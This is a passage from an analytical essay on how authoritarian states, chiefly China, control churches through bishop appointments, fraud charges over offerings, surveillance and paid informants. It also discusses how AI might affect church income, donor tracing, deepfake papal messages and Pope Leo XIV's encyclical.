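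In April 2016 President Xi Jinping told a national conference that he would "Sinicize" religion, meaning that worship and teaching should reflect Chinese culture and fit a socialist society. Since 2021 clergy have had to support the Communist Party's leadership. A law that took effect on 1 July 2026 makes the policy a duty of religious groups, schools and places of worship. The policy has been harshest for Muslims in Xinjiang, where the authorities have punished people for merely owning digital recitations of the Quran.

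Some Catholic leaders, including Cardinal Stephen Chow of Hong Kong, defend Sinicization as the ordinary process by which a faith takes root in a local culture. The Pillar's *Chinese bishops praise sinicization as synodality at conference in Rome* reports that Chow also described it as aligning religion with the party's ideology, which is roughly how its critics describe it. In December 2023, the Patriotic Association published a five-year plan for Sinicizing Catholicism that used the word "Sinicization" 73 times and did not mention the Holy See.

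### The agreement on bishops

For decades China's official Catholic church consecrated bishops without the pope's approval, and the pope appointed others whom the government did not recognise. China and the Holy See signed a provisional agreement in September 2018 to end this. They renewed it for two years in 2020 and again in 2022, then for four years in 2024, extending it to October 2028.

The text is secret, but Aleteia's *Chinese bishops* (2026) describes how appointments work in practice. A candidate usually emerges from an election that the Patriotic Association organises. His name goes to Rome, where the pope may approve it. Both sides announce the appointment on the day the new bishop is consecrated, Beijing a few hours before Rome. By October 2026 they had made 21 appointments this way, seven of them under Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025.

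This reverses the arrangement that Gomułka accepted in Poland in 1956. There the Church chose its bishops and the state could veto them, whereas in China a state-run body chooses and the pope can veto. Choosing candidates usually gives more control than vetoing them. According to a Human Rights Watch review of the agreement in April 2026, no pope had yet used the veto, even after Beijing broke the terms by appointing bishops on its own. The last such appointment was in Shanghai, where Pope Francis accepted the government's choice, Shen Bin, in 2023.

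An unused veto may still have some effect. Chinese officials might avoid candidates they expect Rome to reject, and outsiders would have trouble detecting a refusal made in secret talks. Beijing has not appointed a bishop unilaterally since the Shanghai case. But that case shows how weak the pope's position is when the government ignores him, because he must either approve the bishop afterwards or reopen the split that the agreement was supposed to heal.

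The Holy See mostly defends the agreement on grounds of church unity. Vatican News' *Holy See and China extend Provisional Agreement on appointment of bishops* (2024) credits it with bringing every bishop in China into communion with the pope and getting Beijing to recognise several bishops it had ignored. Two more underground bishops were recognised in September 2025, according to Catholic World Report's *China ordains 18th bishop under Vatican agreement* (2026). Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state and the agreement's chief architect, told reporters at a conference in November 2026 that "all agreements are imperfect, and so is the one on China". In his speech there, he said that every step the Holy See had taken towards China was meant to protect the bond between the pope and the Chinese bishops, according to Avvenire's *Chiesa e Cina, Leone XIV* (2026).

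The agreement has largely achieved that aim, but its effect on autonomy looks worse. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the authorities have used the agreement to push underground Catholics into the official church. A member of an underground community who left China in 2024 said that officials arrested priests and told them, "The Vatican has ordered you to join the Patriotic Association."

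The Vatican had given no such order. In its 2019 guidelines, it accepted that some clergy could not register in good conscience, according to Angelus News' *Centennial of Chinese bishops highlights tension over sinicization, Rome ties*. But a priest in a police station cannot check this, and the signed agreement makes the officer's claim believable. Beijing has had more success than Poland's communists, who tried in the 1970s to use Rome's diplomats to bypass the local bishops, an attempt that collapsed when a Polish cardinal became pope.

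The passage of time also helps the government. One priest abroad told Human Rights Watch that many underground bishops were old and that neither side was appointing new ones. A Vatican official told Aleteia that six or seven bishops still lack Beijing's recognition. Bishops James Su Zhimin, who is 94, and Xin Wenzhi remain forcibly disappeared.

Human Rights Watch's evidence is limited because the Chinese government doesn't let independent researchers in. The organisation relied on nine people outside the country with first-hand knowledge, along with outside experts and official documents. People who have fled are more likely than others to have had bad experiences. China's foreign ministry told the Associated Press that the organisation "fabricates all manner of lies and rumors", according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), but did not answer the specific claims in that statement.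 Aleteia's sources, who are friendlier to the agreement, give some support to the critics. One at the Vatican said everything had become "much more complicated than it was in the beginning", and others noted that the pressure came without the killings that Christians face in Myanmar.

In December 2025 the official Catholic bodies adopted rules that require all clergy, including nuns, to hand in their travel documents. Priests must apply to get their passports back, even for a private holiday. Other rules from 2025 forbid foreigners to preach or lead group worship without authorisation. Chinese bishops need permission to leave the country, while Nicaragua's bishops fear that their government will not let them back in if they visit the pope. China's government can also decide which bishops represent the country. Joseph Li Shan, the archbishop of Beijing, said at the November 2026 conference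 in Rome that state regulation fully guarantees the Church's normal work.

Protestant house churches have no pope for the government to negotiate with. They also have nobody outside China with the authority to replace an arrested pastor, unless they have given someone that authority themselves.

### Offerings as fraud

A pastor of an unregistered church can now go to prison for taking a collection. According to Human Rights in China's *China's Religious Crackdown Continues*, courts treat any unregistered church as an illegal organisation. Its pastor usually has no government clergy certificate, so the courts find that he is impersonating a clergyman and conclude that he obtained his members' offerings by deception.

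The donors' view makes little difference. At the trial of Zhang Chunlei, an elder of a church in Guiyang, several believers testified that they had given voluntarily and that nobody had misled them. The court still convicted him and, in July 2024, sentenced him to five years in prison. In another case, police reportedly pressed believers to say that their leaders had defrauded them, presumably because prosecutors thought the fraud case was weak without victims.

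Lack of registration also makes it hard to keep a church's property separate from its leaders' property. Ganquan Church in Hefei, which had 400 to 500 worshippers, pooled money to buy a place to meet. The state did not recognise the church, so the deeds were in the names of three members, including Ding Zhongfu, the elder who managed its finances. That was the only practical way to buy the building, but in court it could easily look like personal enrichment. Police raided the homes of 16 members in November 2023. In February 2026 a court sentenced Ding to four years in prison and the pastor, Zhou Songlin, to four and a half. It also ordered 366,000 yuan (about US$55,000) to be confiscated, with any shortfall to come from the two men's homes and savings.

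Police have continued to use the fraud charge. On 4 September 2026 about 100 officers raided Jiaquan Church in Beijing and detained its founder, Xianfeng Edward Cui. They formally arrested him for fraud on 23 October. His wife, Jin Young Gu, told the Associated Press that the accusation concerned members' offerings (Tang, *A pastor at a Beijing underground church has been arrested*). The police did not respond to the agency's questions, so hers is the only public account. In November a court in Xi'an tried Gao Quan Fu, a 70-year-old pastor, in a single day over donations to his church, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Court Holds One-Day Fraud Trial for 70-Year-Old Pastor Over Church Donations* (2026). His wife went on trial five days later as his alleged accomplice. Neither court had announced a verdict.

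Digital payments make these cases easier to prove. Chinese churchgoers commonly use WeChat, an app that combines messages, group chats and payments, so one company holds all the records. *Laying Siege to Faith in the Digital Age*, a guest article by Calvin for Human Rights in China, argues that these records now give prosecutors ready-made evidence. It doesn't cite court files, but the claim is plausible. Polish parishes hid their illegal collections from the tax office by not writing down the totals, but a congregation that pays by phone can't avoid leaving a record.

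Going back to cash would help only a little. In one case prosecutors counted all the donations from a pastor's 18-year ministry as proceeds of fraud, and much of that money must have arrived before phone payments were common. The legal theory that donations are proceeds of fraud matters more here than the payment technology. It also reaches further than Nicaragua's account freezes, which stopped dioceses from using their banks but did not in themselves make it a crime to collect cash.

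Dependence on phones and banks can hurt individual clergy more directly. One man told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had barred a priest from having a bank account, a SIM card or a passport, and that the priest could hardly support himself for more than a day or two. This is a second-hand report of a single case, but the punishment would be easy to repeat because it needs no trial or prison cell.

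### Cameras, registration and online sermons

The authorities have installed cameras inside some official Catholic churches. ChinaAid, an American religious freedom group, reported in 2023 that some official churches in Henan province had begun requiring people to apply in advance to attend services, and that officials filtered the requests. Other churches required this only for major feasts such as Christmas. Priests must submit their teachings for approval. Officials in many places keep children out of church, although national regulations do not forbid children to worship.

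Some of the most effective changes are simpler. Catholics whose congregations had been forced into the official church told Human Rights Watch that officials had moved Mass to hours when few people could come. In one place, officials cancelled the choir and shuttered the windows so that nobody outside could see people praying. In Leipzig and Gdańsk, churches mattered to the opposition partly because people could see how many others had come. Officials can prevent that by closing the shutters and moving Mass, without closing the church.

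Cameras can also reduce attendance even if nobody watches the footage, because worshippers can't tell whether anyone does. One Catholic who left China in 2023 had stopped going to church to avoid surveillance. Others in Inner Mongolia held fake wedding parties to pray together away from the official premises.

None of this is good evidence that AI is used inside churches. Human Rights Watch's account of Catholic life describes cameras, but not software that recognises worshippers' faces or analyses sermons. Police in China use face recognition in many public places, so some church cameras may well be connected to it, but the presence of cameras doesn't show that they are. A clerk with a list of names could run the registration scheme in Henan without AI.

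The clearest documented case of automated screening is in Xinjiang. In the late 2010s, police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, phones and official files and flagged people for investigation. Police recorded behaviours in it such as enthusiastically collecting money for a mosque. Even this system used fairly simple rules and depended on large numbers of officers to enter information and visit the people it flagged. A government can therefore automate part of the search for committed believers, but Xinjiang was also full of checkpoints and detention camps, so nobody can say how much the software added.

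The state has also tried to curb online preaching. A code of conduct from September 2025 bans live-streamed services and prayer meetings and forbids clergy to preach on websites without a special licence. Only state-registered denominations may have websites. Internet companies probably use automated filters to enforce some of these rules, as they do with other banned material. House churches had been relying on online services because the police kept closing their buildings.

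### The Zion Church arrests

Zion Church in Beijing used the internet to escape local police and then became a national target. Its founder, Jin Mingri, also known as Ezra Jin, took part in the Tiananmen protests of 1989. In 2018 officials told the church to install 24 cameras in its main building. It refused, and in September they shut the building down.

Zion Church moved its services to Zoom. During the pandemic it made its links public, and its Sunday sermons often drew ten thousand or more people at once. Small groups in many cities followed the same services. A local police chief can close a hall or cut off its electricity, but neither does much to a church that meets online and in many cities. Calvin argues that this is why party leaders stopped treating Zion as a local nuisance and began to see it as a national risk.

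In October 2025 police detained nearly 30 of its pastors and staff in several cities and took many of them to Beihai, on the south coast. In November they formally arrested 18 people, including Jin. The first charge, illegally using information networks, carries up to three years in prison, according to The Standard's *China underground church pastors arrested face up to 3 years in jail*. Prosecutors later replaced it with fraud and illegal business operations. A fraud conviction can mean ten years, and in 2025 a preacher at another church, Yang Rongli, received fifteen.

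Police released nine of the detainees on bail in June 2026. Jin went free on 4 July after President Donald Trump raised his case with Xi. Two weeks after Jin rejoined his family in the United States, prosecutors indicted the eight people still in detention, including Wang Cong, a pastor with a four-year-old daughter. The Straits Times' *Families of detained Chinese Christians cling to faith in legal limbo* reports that the authorities accuse Wang of fraudulently collecting about 660,000 yuan (about US$100,000) between 2019 and 2025.

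The court postponed the August trial after defence lawyers protested that they had not had enough time to read the files, according to ChinaAid's *News Roundup* (2026). In September one of the lawyers, Ruth Wang, fled to Taiwan because officials had threatened to close her firm. The eight were still in detention in November.

Jin's release shows that foreign pressure can free a well-known pastor. But the pressure came from a president who wanted one man released, and it had no obvious benefit for the people who had worked under Jin. A pope can at least keep refusing to recognise a bishop's replacement long after the news coverage has ended.

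Other churches faced raids in the same period. In December 2025 police arrested more than 100 members of a church in Yayang, in Zhejiang province, over two days, and offered bounties for two of its leaders. Human Rights Watch reported in January that hundreds of armed and special police had surrounded the church with bulldozers that month. In September police in Chengdu detained 11 Christians, most of them over 60. Registration does not always protect clergy. Wang Sanyuan, the 73-year-old pastor of a registered church in Shandong, disappeared into detention in March 2026, and officials have not said why.

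### Why the unregistered churches persist

Jin's daughter, Grace, says Zion is still operating at the same level as before the arrests. She has an interest in saying so, but the church had prepared for losses. Christianity Daily, relaying a report by the advocacy group Christian Solidarity Worldwide, describes "walk and worship", in which members listen to recorded sermons and hymns in a park with friends or alone on the way to work. Pastors can make the recordings anywhere, and some of Zion's live in South Korea and Thailand. The acting senior pastor, Sean Long, was in the United States when police arrested his colleagues. These leaders abroad give the church a rough substitute for a transnational hierarchy.

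Smaller churches survive in part because officials tolerate them. After police sealed Jiaquan's premises in 2019, its members met in smaller groups in different places. In 2023 officers warned Cui that he should lead only one church with fewer than 100 people. The warning implied that officials might leave a church of 80 alone. The government seems to worry most about size and links between cities.

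Local police may also be less interested in arrests than the leadership is. David Tang, a pastor in Wenzhou, reportedly got on well with the officers there. In August 2026 police from Shanghai detained him and six others, and the Wenzhou police disapproved of the operation, according to Christian Solidarity Worldwide's sources. In a national campaign, the leadership can bypass friendly local officers, but it has to send officers from elsewhere each time.

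The members' commitment matters at least as much. People who join a house church know that they may lose a job or see their pastor go to prison, and they would risk much less at a legal church nearby. Arresting the leaders doesn't change the members' reasons for avoiding the legal church.

A church can survive very well and still lose much of its power to check a ruler. Zion has kept a good deal of its autonomy, but it did so by giving up the meetings that would give it leverage. Members who listen to the same sermon on separate walks are still believers, and they may still give money. But they can't see each other, shelter a fugitive in a church hall or fill a square, and they may not know which of their neighbours belongs.

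### Paid informants

In the first half of 2026, more than a dozen Chinese cities introduced measures to encourage or reward reports of illegal religious activity, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Chengdu pays up to 800 yuan, about US$120, for a tip that officials can verify. Honghe prefecture in Yunnan lists 35 kinds of reportable activity, including worship in private homes and preaching in WeChat groups. Haidong, in Qinghai, ordered hotels and travel agencies to screen the events they host. A change in the law on 1 January had made "illegal religious activities" punishable by 5 to 15 days of detention without a criminal trial.

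CBN News' *Chinese Authorities Offer Cash to Citizens to Spy on Christian Neighbors* reports that in 2021 a district of Qiqihar, in the north-east, offered 1,000 yuan for tips about religious activity, and that similar schemes existed in Xinjiang from 2013 and in Guangdong from 2019. After more than a decade of investment in surveillance, officials would presumably have less reason to pay for tips if cameras and software could find every prayer meeting.

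Digital surveillance is most likely to miss religious meetings in private homes. A camera in the lobby can record eight people entering a block of flats on a Sunday morning, but it can't easily show whether they came for a Bible class or a birthday party. A payment record shows who sent money to whom, but seldom why. A neighbour on the same landing, however, can hear the singing. Police could collect more data and use AI to look for suspicious patterns, but they would have to deal with the many innocent people it flagged.

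The rewards are fairly weak evidence that the technology has failed, though, because officials may want informants for other reasons. A witness is useful in court even when the police already know about a meeting. A public offer of 800 yuan also frightens people and makes them wary of newcomers, even if no one claims it. After a few cities announced rewards, officials elsewhere may have copied them to show Beijing that they were enforcing the new law. Human Rights Watch does not report how many tips the police received or how many led to an arrest.

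Human Rights Watch reviewed an internal paper from September 2025, attributed to a high-level party body, which says that parents must not teach their children religion at home and that schools should guide pupils to report such teaching. The organisation could not verify the paper. If it is genuine, the leadership still expected to need children to report what their parents say at home.

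## What AI could do to church money and foreign ties

Chinese police pay neighbours to report prayer meetings, but they can find many donations remotely because churchgoers pay by phone. More capable AI would make that search easier. It could also reduce donations by taking over work that people now do for wages. Its effect on a church's foreign ties is harder to predict. A pope's right to appoint bishops doesn't depend on technology, but believers in a closed country often learn of his decisions through phones and websites that their government controls.

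### If wages fall and profits rise

Nobody seems to have studied how AI affects religious income, so any forecast rests on arithmetic and on how churches have funded themselves in the past. A country's income goes partly to workers and partly to owners of assets such as company shares, machines and land. If AI does more of the work, more of the income could go to the owners, though economists disagree about how large the shift will be. Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical (a formal papal letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Global Catholic's commentary *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) reports that he warns in it of returns on capital replacing income from labour.

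Suppose a church has 1,000 member households that each earn $40,000 a year in wages and give the church 1 per cent of that. The church also has a $5 million endowment, an invested fund whose returns it spends, and the return is 4 per cent a year. Now suppose AI halves the wages and raises the return.

| Yearly income | Before | Wages halve, return rises to 6% | Wages halve, return rises to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
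| Gifts from 1,000 households | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Endowment of $5 million | $200,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Share from the endowment | 33% | 60% | 67% |

With a return of 6 per cent the church loses a sixth of its income, while a church with no endowment would lose half. At 8 per cent, shown in the last column, the church loses nothing, but two-thirds of its money now comes from a single fund, so a government could ruin it more easily. Nicaragua's government reportedly froze the bank accounts of every Catholic diocese, and it could presumably have frozen an investment fund as easily.

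Real households wouldn't all keep giving 1 per cent. A family living on $20,000 may have nothing left after rent, while a committed family may give more because the parish is in trouble. Falling wages would also reduce what the church pays its own staff. If a church lived on its $400,000 collection alone and spent $250,000 of it on pay, halving that pay would cut its costs to $275,000. With the collection down to $200,000, it would be short by $75,000 rather than $200,000, though many more people would be asking it for food.

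The 1,000 households in the example together lose $20 million a year. If that money went to factory owners who belonged to the same church and gave 1 per cent of it, the collection would recover completely. But the owners might live abroad, or need the ruler's permission to do business. A government can threaten one donor of $200,000 much more easily than 1,000 families. If Gill is right that bishops speak up for the poor when they are afraid of losing them, the bishops might also start listening to the owners more than to the poor.

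The government might instead replace the lost wages with a benefit of $20,000 per household. The collection would return to $400,000, but half of it would come from the benefit. Officials could then stop paying the benefit to anyone who donated. The priests would still have no state salary, but their income would depend on the state almost as much as the pay of Czechoslovak priests did.

Church taxes could fall faster than wages. In Germany the tax office collects a church tax from members, set at 8 or 9 per cent of their income tax, which takes a smaller share of low wages than of high ones. In a simplified example, the first $10,000 is tax-free and the state takes 25 per cent of the rest. Someone earning $40,000 pays $7,500 in income tax and, at 9 per cent, $675 in church tax. If their wage halves to $20,000, their income tax falls to $2,500 and their church tax to $225, a drop of two-thirds.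 German banks also withhold church tax on members' investment income, which would make up some of the loss if enough investors were church members. Under an autocrat, the larger risk is that the state may stop collecting the tax, as East Germany did in the 1950s.

The Shia religious tax, *khums*, would respond even more sharply. Believers generally owe it on what remains after a year's living expenses, so a worker whose wage only covers those expenses owes nothing. Senior clerics would depend more on merchants and other owners.

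Gifts from abroad would depend on how AI affected donors' incomes. A foundation that lives on investments might have more to give, but a foreign parish that relies on collections would have less. Each gift would also go further in a country where wages had fallen. If wages halved, $10,000 could pay twice as many parish workers. Foreign money could therefore become more important to churches in poor autocracies even if donors gave no more of it, although it would still have to pass through banks the ruler controls.

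### How screening finds small gifts

Small gifts helped protect the Polish Church partly because nobody had time to investigate every donor. The church in the example receives only $400 a year from each household. If an officer needed half an hour to investigate each one, 1,000 households would take him about three months, and a million would keep 250 officers busy for a year.

Electronic payments and automated screening remove most of the work of tracing a church's donors. A payment record normally includes the sender, recipient, amount and time, and often a short note. If the police know who a church's treasurer is, they can list everyone who has paid her. If they don't, software can search for her account, mostly with simple rules. It can look for an account that receives small round sums from the same 60 people every Sunday morning, then compare those people's phone locations to see whether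 they spend Sunday mornings in the same building.

Advanced AI would probably add the ability to interpret messages and payment patterns. It could work out from a group chat that "birthday money" means the offering, or notice that members had begun to send their gifts on Wednesdays through a shopkeeper. It could then summarize the evidence on each donor, which is the slow part for a human investigator. These are inferences from what such systems can do with other records. In the Chinese donation cases, prosecutors used payments against pastors, but the cases do not show AI finding the donors.

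Screening would still make many mistakes. In a hypothetical city of 5 million adults, 50,000 give to unregistered churches. A good system finds 90 per cent of these donors and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. Its list would have 45,000 correct names and 49,500 wrong ones, so more than half of the people on it would not be donors to these churches. Police could not visit them all, but a ruler who didn't mind frightening innocent people could text a warning to all 94,500 at almost no cost.

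### What cash, land and foreign accounts still protect

Cash leaves no record of who gave it, and a parish can spend it on food, fuel or roof tiles. But it protects donors only while other people use it too. Where nearly everyone pays by phone, a woman who withdraws the same amount of cash every Saturday stands out. A government can also make large cash payments illegal, and the person who counts the collection might be an informer.

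Members can also give their time. The villagers of Przemyśl built churches without permission, and much of what they gave would never have appeared in a bank statement. People who have lost their jobs to AI would have less money but more time, so gifts of labour might rise as collections fell. Volunteers can mend a roof or cook for a hundred people, but a church would still need money to buy equipment such as a transmitter.

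Churches can't hide land, and the state records who owns it. Governments in Poland and Nicaragua confiscated church property. But land provides food and a place to meet, and its income doesn't depend entirely on a bank. Seizing it is also more conspicuous than freezing an account, because officials have to come and remove the people who use it.

Money held in another country is the safest from confiscation. It can support exiled clergy, foreign lawyers and broadcasts from across the border without being sent home. Paying a catechist inside the country is much harder, because the ruler can order the bank to screen the transfer and the police can reach the recipient. West German churches got round this by sending goods that the East German government wanted for itself, such as copper. A government whose economy ran on AI might have less need of such goods, or it might want imported chips just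 as badly.

### The pope's authority

AI does not change who can appoint a Catholic bishop. A ruler can choose a candidate, give him a cathedral and fill the internet with praise for him, but Catholics who believe that only the pope can appoint a bishop will still want to know what the pope decided. Wyszyński's memorial of 1953 relied on this belief. Pressing the pope to agree, as Beijing did over Shanghai in 2023, takes diplomacy rather than AI.

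The pope can also criticise a government that has no police power over him. On 28 September 2026, on his flight home from France, Leo said that fears of AI going rogue were not "fake news". Associated Press' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) notes that President Trump had called such concerns a hoax. The United States isn't an autocracy, so American priests could repeat the pope's words on Sunday without risking arrest, whereas a priest in Managua who repeated papal criticism of Ortega might be expelled to Guatemala within a week. A religious leader abroad can keep speaking under almost any conditions, but he needs people inside the country to hear him and believe that the words are his.

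### Fabricated popes

Within two weeks of Leo's election in May 2025, a forged 36-minute YouTube video appeared to show him denouncing colonialism and praising Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who had come to power in Burkina Faso in a military coup. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports the claim that Leo was answering a letter from Traoré. Catholic News Service (2025) pointed out that the speaker's accent wasn't Leo's. But the video had at least a million views before YouTube closed the account, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican struggles against spread of 'deepfake' images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025).

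Full Fact's *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake* reports that the blurred mouth made a deepfake (an AI-altered recording) very likely, but that someone could have used a voice actor or ordinary editing instead. People could forge papal messages long before AI, which mainly makes forgery cheaper. The clip made Traoré, a military ruler, appear to have the pope's approval, though its maker may have had no link to his government.

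Most fakes reach few people. Catholic News Agency found dozens on YouTube, usually with no more than a few hundred views, on subjects from the Eucharist to the pope's supposed resignation. But AFP's *Pope Leo turns to website widgets to tackle AI-generated fakes* describes a Spanish-language TikTok video with 9.6 million views and another with 32.9 million. The second fooled viewers even though it was labeled as AI-generated.

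Forgers also imitate the people who pass on the pope's words. Some of the YouTube channels used the voices of his translators. The Catholic Herald (2026) describes a video in which a fabricated voice of Robert Barron, an American bishop, announced 15 invented papal reforms, including letting lay people vote in future papal elections. Such forgeries matter more in a closed country, where most believers hear from Rome through a translator or a local bishop and few would recognise Leo's accent.

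The Vatican's communications department has reported hundreds of accounts to the platforms, but new ones appear as fast as old ones disappear, and the department says it cannot refute every fake. It advises people to check quotations against official sites and to assume that anything missing from them is probably false. In February 2026 Leo wrote to bishops inviting them to put a feed of official Vatican news, available in 40 languages, on parish and diocesan websites.

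The advice works well for a Catholic in Ohio. In a country that blocks the Vatican's website, it would lead Catholics to doubt the pope's real statements, because none of them appear on the sites people can reach. A government could reinforce that doubt by releasing several fake papal condemnations of the president and then exposing them, so that many believers who had been fooled would ignore a real one.

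A fake may also need to be believed for only a few hours. The Philippine bishops published their verdict on Marcos's election on a Friday for priests to read out on Sunday. A convincing fake recording of the pope telling priests to wait, released that Saturday night, could have kept some of them quiet even if Rome had denied it by Monday. Chinese officials reportedly invented a Vatican order to underground priests, with no recording to support it. A priest who refused to believe a policeman might hesitate if the policeman played him a message in the pope's voice. There is no published evidence that a government has yet used such a recording against a church.

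Digital signatures would help with part of the problem. The Vatican would hold a secret key, a very large number, and use it to compute a short code for each statement. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the code fitted the text, even without an internet connection, and changing a single word would make the check fail. Believers would need to get the public key in advance from someone they trusted, because the police could otherwise hand out a false one. Signatures also wouldn't help if a message never arrived. Older methods, such as using a courier the bishop has known for years, serve the same purpose and are harder for software to imitate.

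### Contact across a controlled network

A government that runs the country's networks can block Vatican sites and record who contacts whom abroad. AI would let it read far more messages, in any language, instead of just searching for banned words. Encryption can hide the contents of a message, but often not the fact that a priest's phone connected to a foreign service. In Nicaragua, police inspect priests' phones, so encryption may not hide the contents either.

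Poor contact with local Catholics could gradually weaken Rome's power over the appointment of bishops. Papal envoys normally ask clergy and lay people in confidence about possible bishops. If those people think software reads their letters, they are less likely to write that a candidate meets the security service every month. The pope would keep his full right to choose, but he would know less about the candidates and might appoint an informer by mistake. The Vatican also has secrets to protect. Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026) reports that the Vatican has increased its cybersecurity partnerships and introduced formal AI guidelines inside Vatican City.

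AI would also help churches, perhaps small ones most. A parish council that speaks only a regional language could send Rome a readable report within minutes and read the reply in its own language. A program on a laptop can translate the text without sending it to a company or through the state's network. Fewer people would then handle a sensitive letter, so the state would have fewer chances to recruit one of them as an informant.

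Savings on administration could matter even more. Chile's Vicariate of Solidarity needed social workers, lawyers and archivists to build its files. With AI, a few people might now sort witness statements, notice that two prisoners had described the same cell, and draft court petitions in an afternoon. Chile's judges would still have rejected the petitions. But AI could help a diocese maintain its records and accounts while its senior staff were in exile, and help a house church with pastors in three countries organise itself almost as well as an institution with a head office.

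In February 2026, Pope Leo told priests not to use AI to write their homilies, according to Axios. The Catholic Church could still use AI for much of its paperwork, but a commercial service might keep copies of whatever a parish typed into it, and a government might demand those copies.

### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the Vatican commission

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers, and presented it ten days later. In it, he mainly objects to concentrated power. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) quotes his warnings that AI tends to strengthen those who already have money, expertise and data, and that power in a few hands tends to escape public oversight. He asks for stricter state and international regulation of AI companies. He also argues that giving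 AI systems a moral code is not enough if only a few people decide its contents.

The encyclical applies the old Catholic principle of subsidiarity to this problem. Under this principle, decisions should stay with the smallest body competent to make them, and Catholics have traditionally used it to defend families, associations and local communities against the state. According to Global Catholic, Leo argues that companies and platforms are now taking over these decisions because they set the terms on which people find information, make contact and earn a living. He also counts algorithms, data and digital infrastructure among the goods that should benefit everyone. The commentary criticizes him for not explaining how such goods would be shared and for treating the technology industry as more uniform than it is.

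State regulation is an awkward remedy for a church under an autocrat, because a government that can order a payment company to protect its customers can also order it to hand over a list of donors. A bishop in that situation could cite the encyclical's criticism of invasive surveillance and its insistence that people, not machines, must take responsibility for lethal force. He could also cite the older meaning of subsidiarity, which still applies, against a ministry that wanted to approve every payment his parishes made. But a new encyclical does not make bishops more willing to use its arguments. Under the junta, most Argentine bishops did little with the Second Vatican Council's teaching on human rights.

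Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who spoke at the presentation, says in Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* that AI developers need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". The Church is well placed to be one, since it doesn't sell AI and its head doesn't face re-election. Its endowments complicate this, because a diocese that owned shares in AI companies would profit from the shift in income that the pope warns about.

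The Vatican's new commission on AI has the much narrower job of helping Vatican bodies work together and share information about their AI projects, including policies on AI use within the Holy See. The Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) sets up the commission with representatives from seven of these bodies, including the departments for doctrine, communication and education. One of the seven coordinates the group for a year at a time, starting with the department for human development under Cardinal Michael Czerny. The text gives the commission no power over dioceses, companies or governments.

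The Holy See's interdicasterial commission on AI first met on 17 June 2026. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) lists possible first steps, such as mapping existing projects and working on guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI. According to Vatican City State, a separate five-member commission deals with AI in the Vatican's territory and draws on legal, telecommunications and security officials.

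Neither body can reopen a frozen account or get a message past a censor. But the first includes the communications department, and its members want to work with national bishops' conferences. They could agree on a way for bishops to check that an instruction really comes from Rome, and teach it to them before their governments cut them off.

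## What AI could do to belief and trust among members

A bishop who can prove that his instructions are genuine still needs people who will act on them. Committed believers funded the Polish Church after the state took its land, and others kept Zion Church going after police arrested its pastors. There could be fewer such believers if AI provides some of what they now get from a congregation, or persuades them to give up particular views. AI could also help the police find the few members who organise the rest.

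### Why strict groups hold together

In *Sacrifice and stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone wanted to explain why religious groups with strange rules and burdensome prohibitions often do well. He treats religion as a club good, meaning something that members produce and enjoy together. A hymn sounds better when everyone sings, and a sick member gets more help when many people visit. Each member gains from the others' effort and is tempted to let them do the work. A church can see whether someone drinks or wears the right clothes more easily than it can measure sincerity.

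As a simplified example, suppose a church has 60 committed members who each give it 10 hours a month and 40 half-hearted members who each give one. Each member's benefit equals the average number of hours given, which is 6.4. The church then bans alcohol and requires plain dress. These rules reduce a committed member's benefit by only 2, because most of her friends belong to the church and dress as she does. They reduce a half-hearted member's benefit by 10, because he looks odd at work and can't go to the pub. The 40 half-hearted members leave, and the average rises to 10. Each committed member's net benefit rises from 6.4 to 8, even though the rules do nothing useful in themselves.

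Carvalho's *Religious Clubs* points out that membership also changes whom people spend their time with. Someone whose friends all belong to the same congregation would lose most of them by leaving.

Large churches can't screen people this strictly. *An Economic Theory of Church Strictness* summarises earlier models in which members become harder to monitor as a group grows, so sects stay small and big churches ask for less. The Polish Church asked little of most Catholics, but it could fill a square in Warsaw, which a sect of 60 people could not. A group strict enough to trust all its members is therefore usually too small to threaten a ruler. Lukewarm members are also useful to a large church because some of them become committed later.

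Strict rules offer limited protection against informers. They put off people who would join out of curiosity, but the police can pay an agent to give up alcohol. In the example, a stipend worth 12 a month would more than make up for what he gives up. Strictness does make informers expensive. If a group trusts newcomers only after two years of weekly meetings, the police have to support an agent for two years before he hears anything useful. They can avoid this expense by recruiting someone the group already trusts, as they did with pastors in East Germany.

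AI could make it cheaper for police to plant informers in online groups. Software could pose as a believer and answer prayer requests every day for two years, in ten thousand chat groups at once. A church that tests newcomers only by their patience online would then keep out few informers. Police would still need a person to infiltrate a group that expects newcomers to carry chairs and sit with the dying.

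### Robot preachers

Believers judge their clergy partly by the sacrifices the clergy make. Researchers who study how religions spread call fasting, celibacy and similar acts credibility-enhancing displays, because someone who didn't believe what he preached would lose by doing them. Popiełuszko's sermons about fear were presumably more convincing because he had good reason to be afraid. A robot has nothing to give up, and Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested whether this makes robots less effective preachers in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023).

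Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar has preached since 2019. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human priest, excluding people who had come specifically to see the robot. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could donate any amount of it to the temple. Eighty per cent of those who heard the priest donated, compared with 68 per cent of those who heard Mindar. But the two groups heard different sermons, and their beliefs differed from the start. In the priest's audience, 62 per cent believed in God, compared with 39 per cent in Mindar's. The gap in donations remained when the researchers controlled for people's beliefs and earlier gifts.

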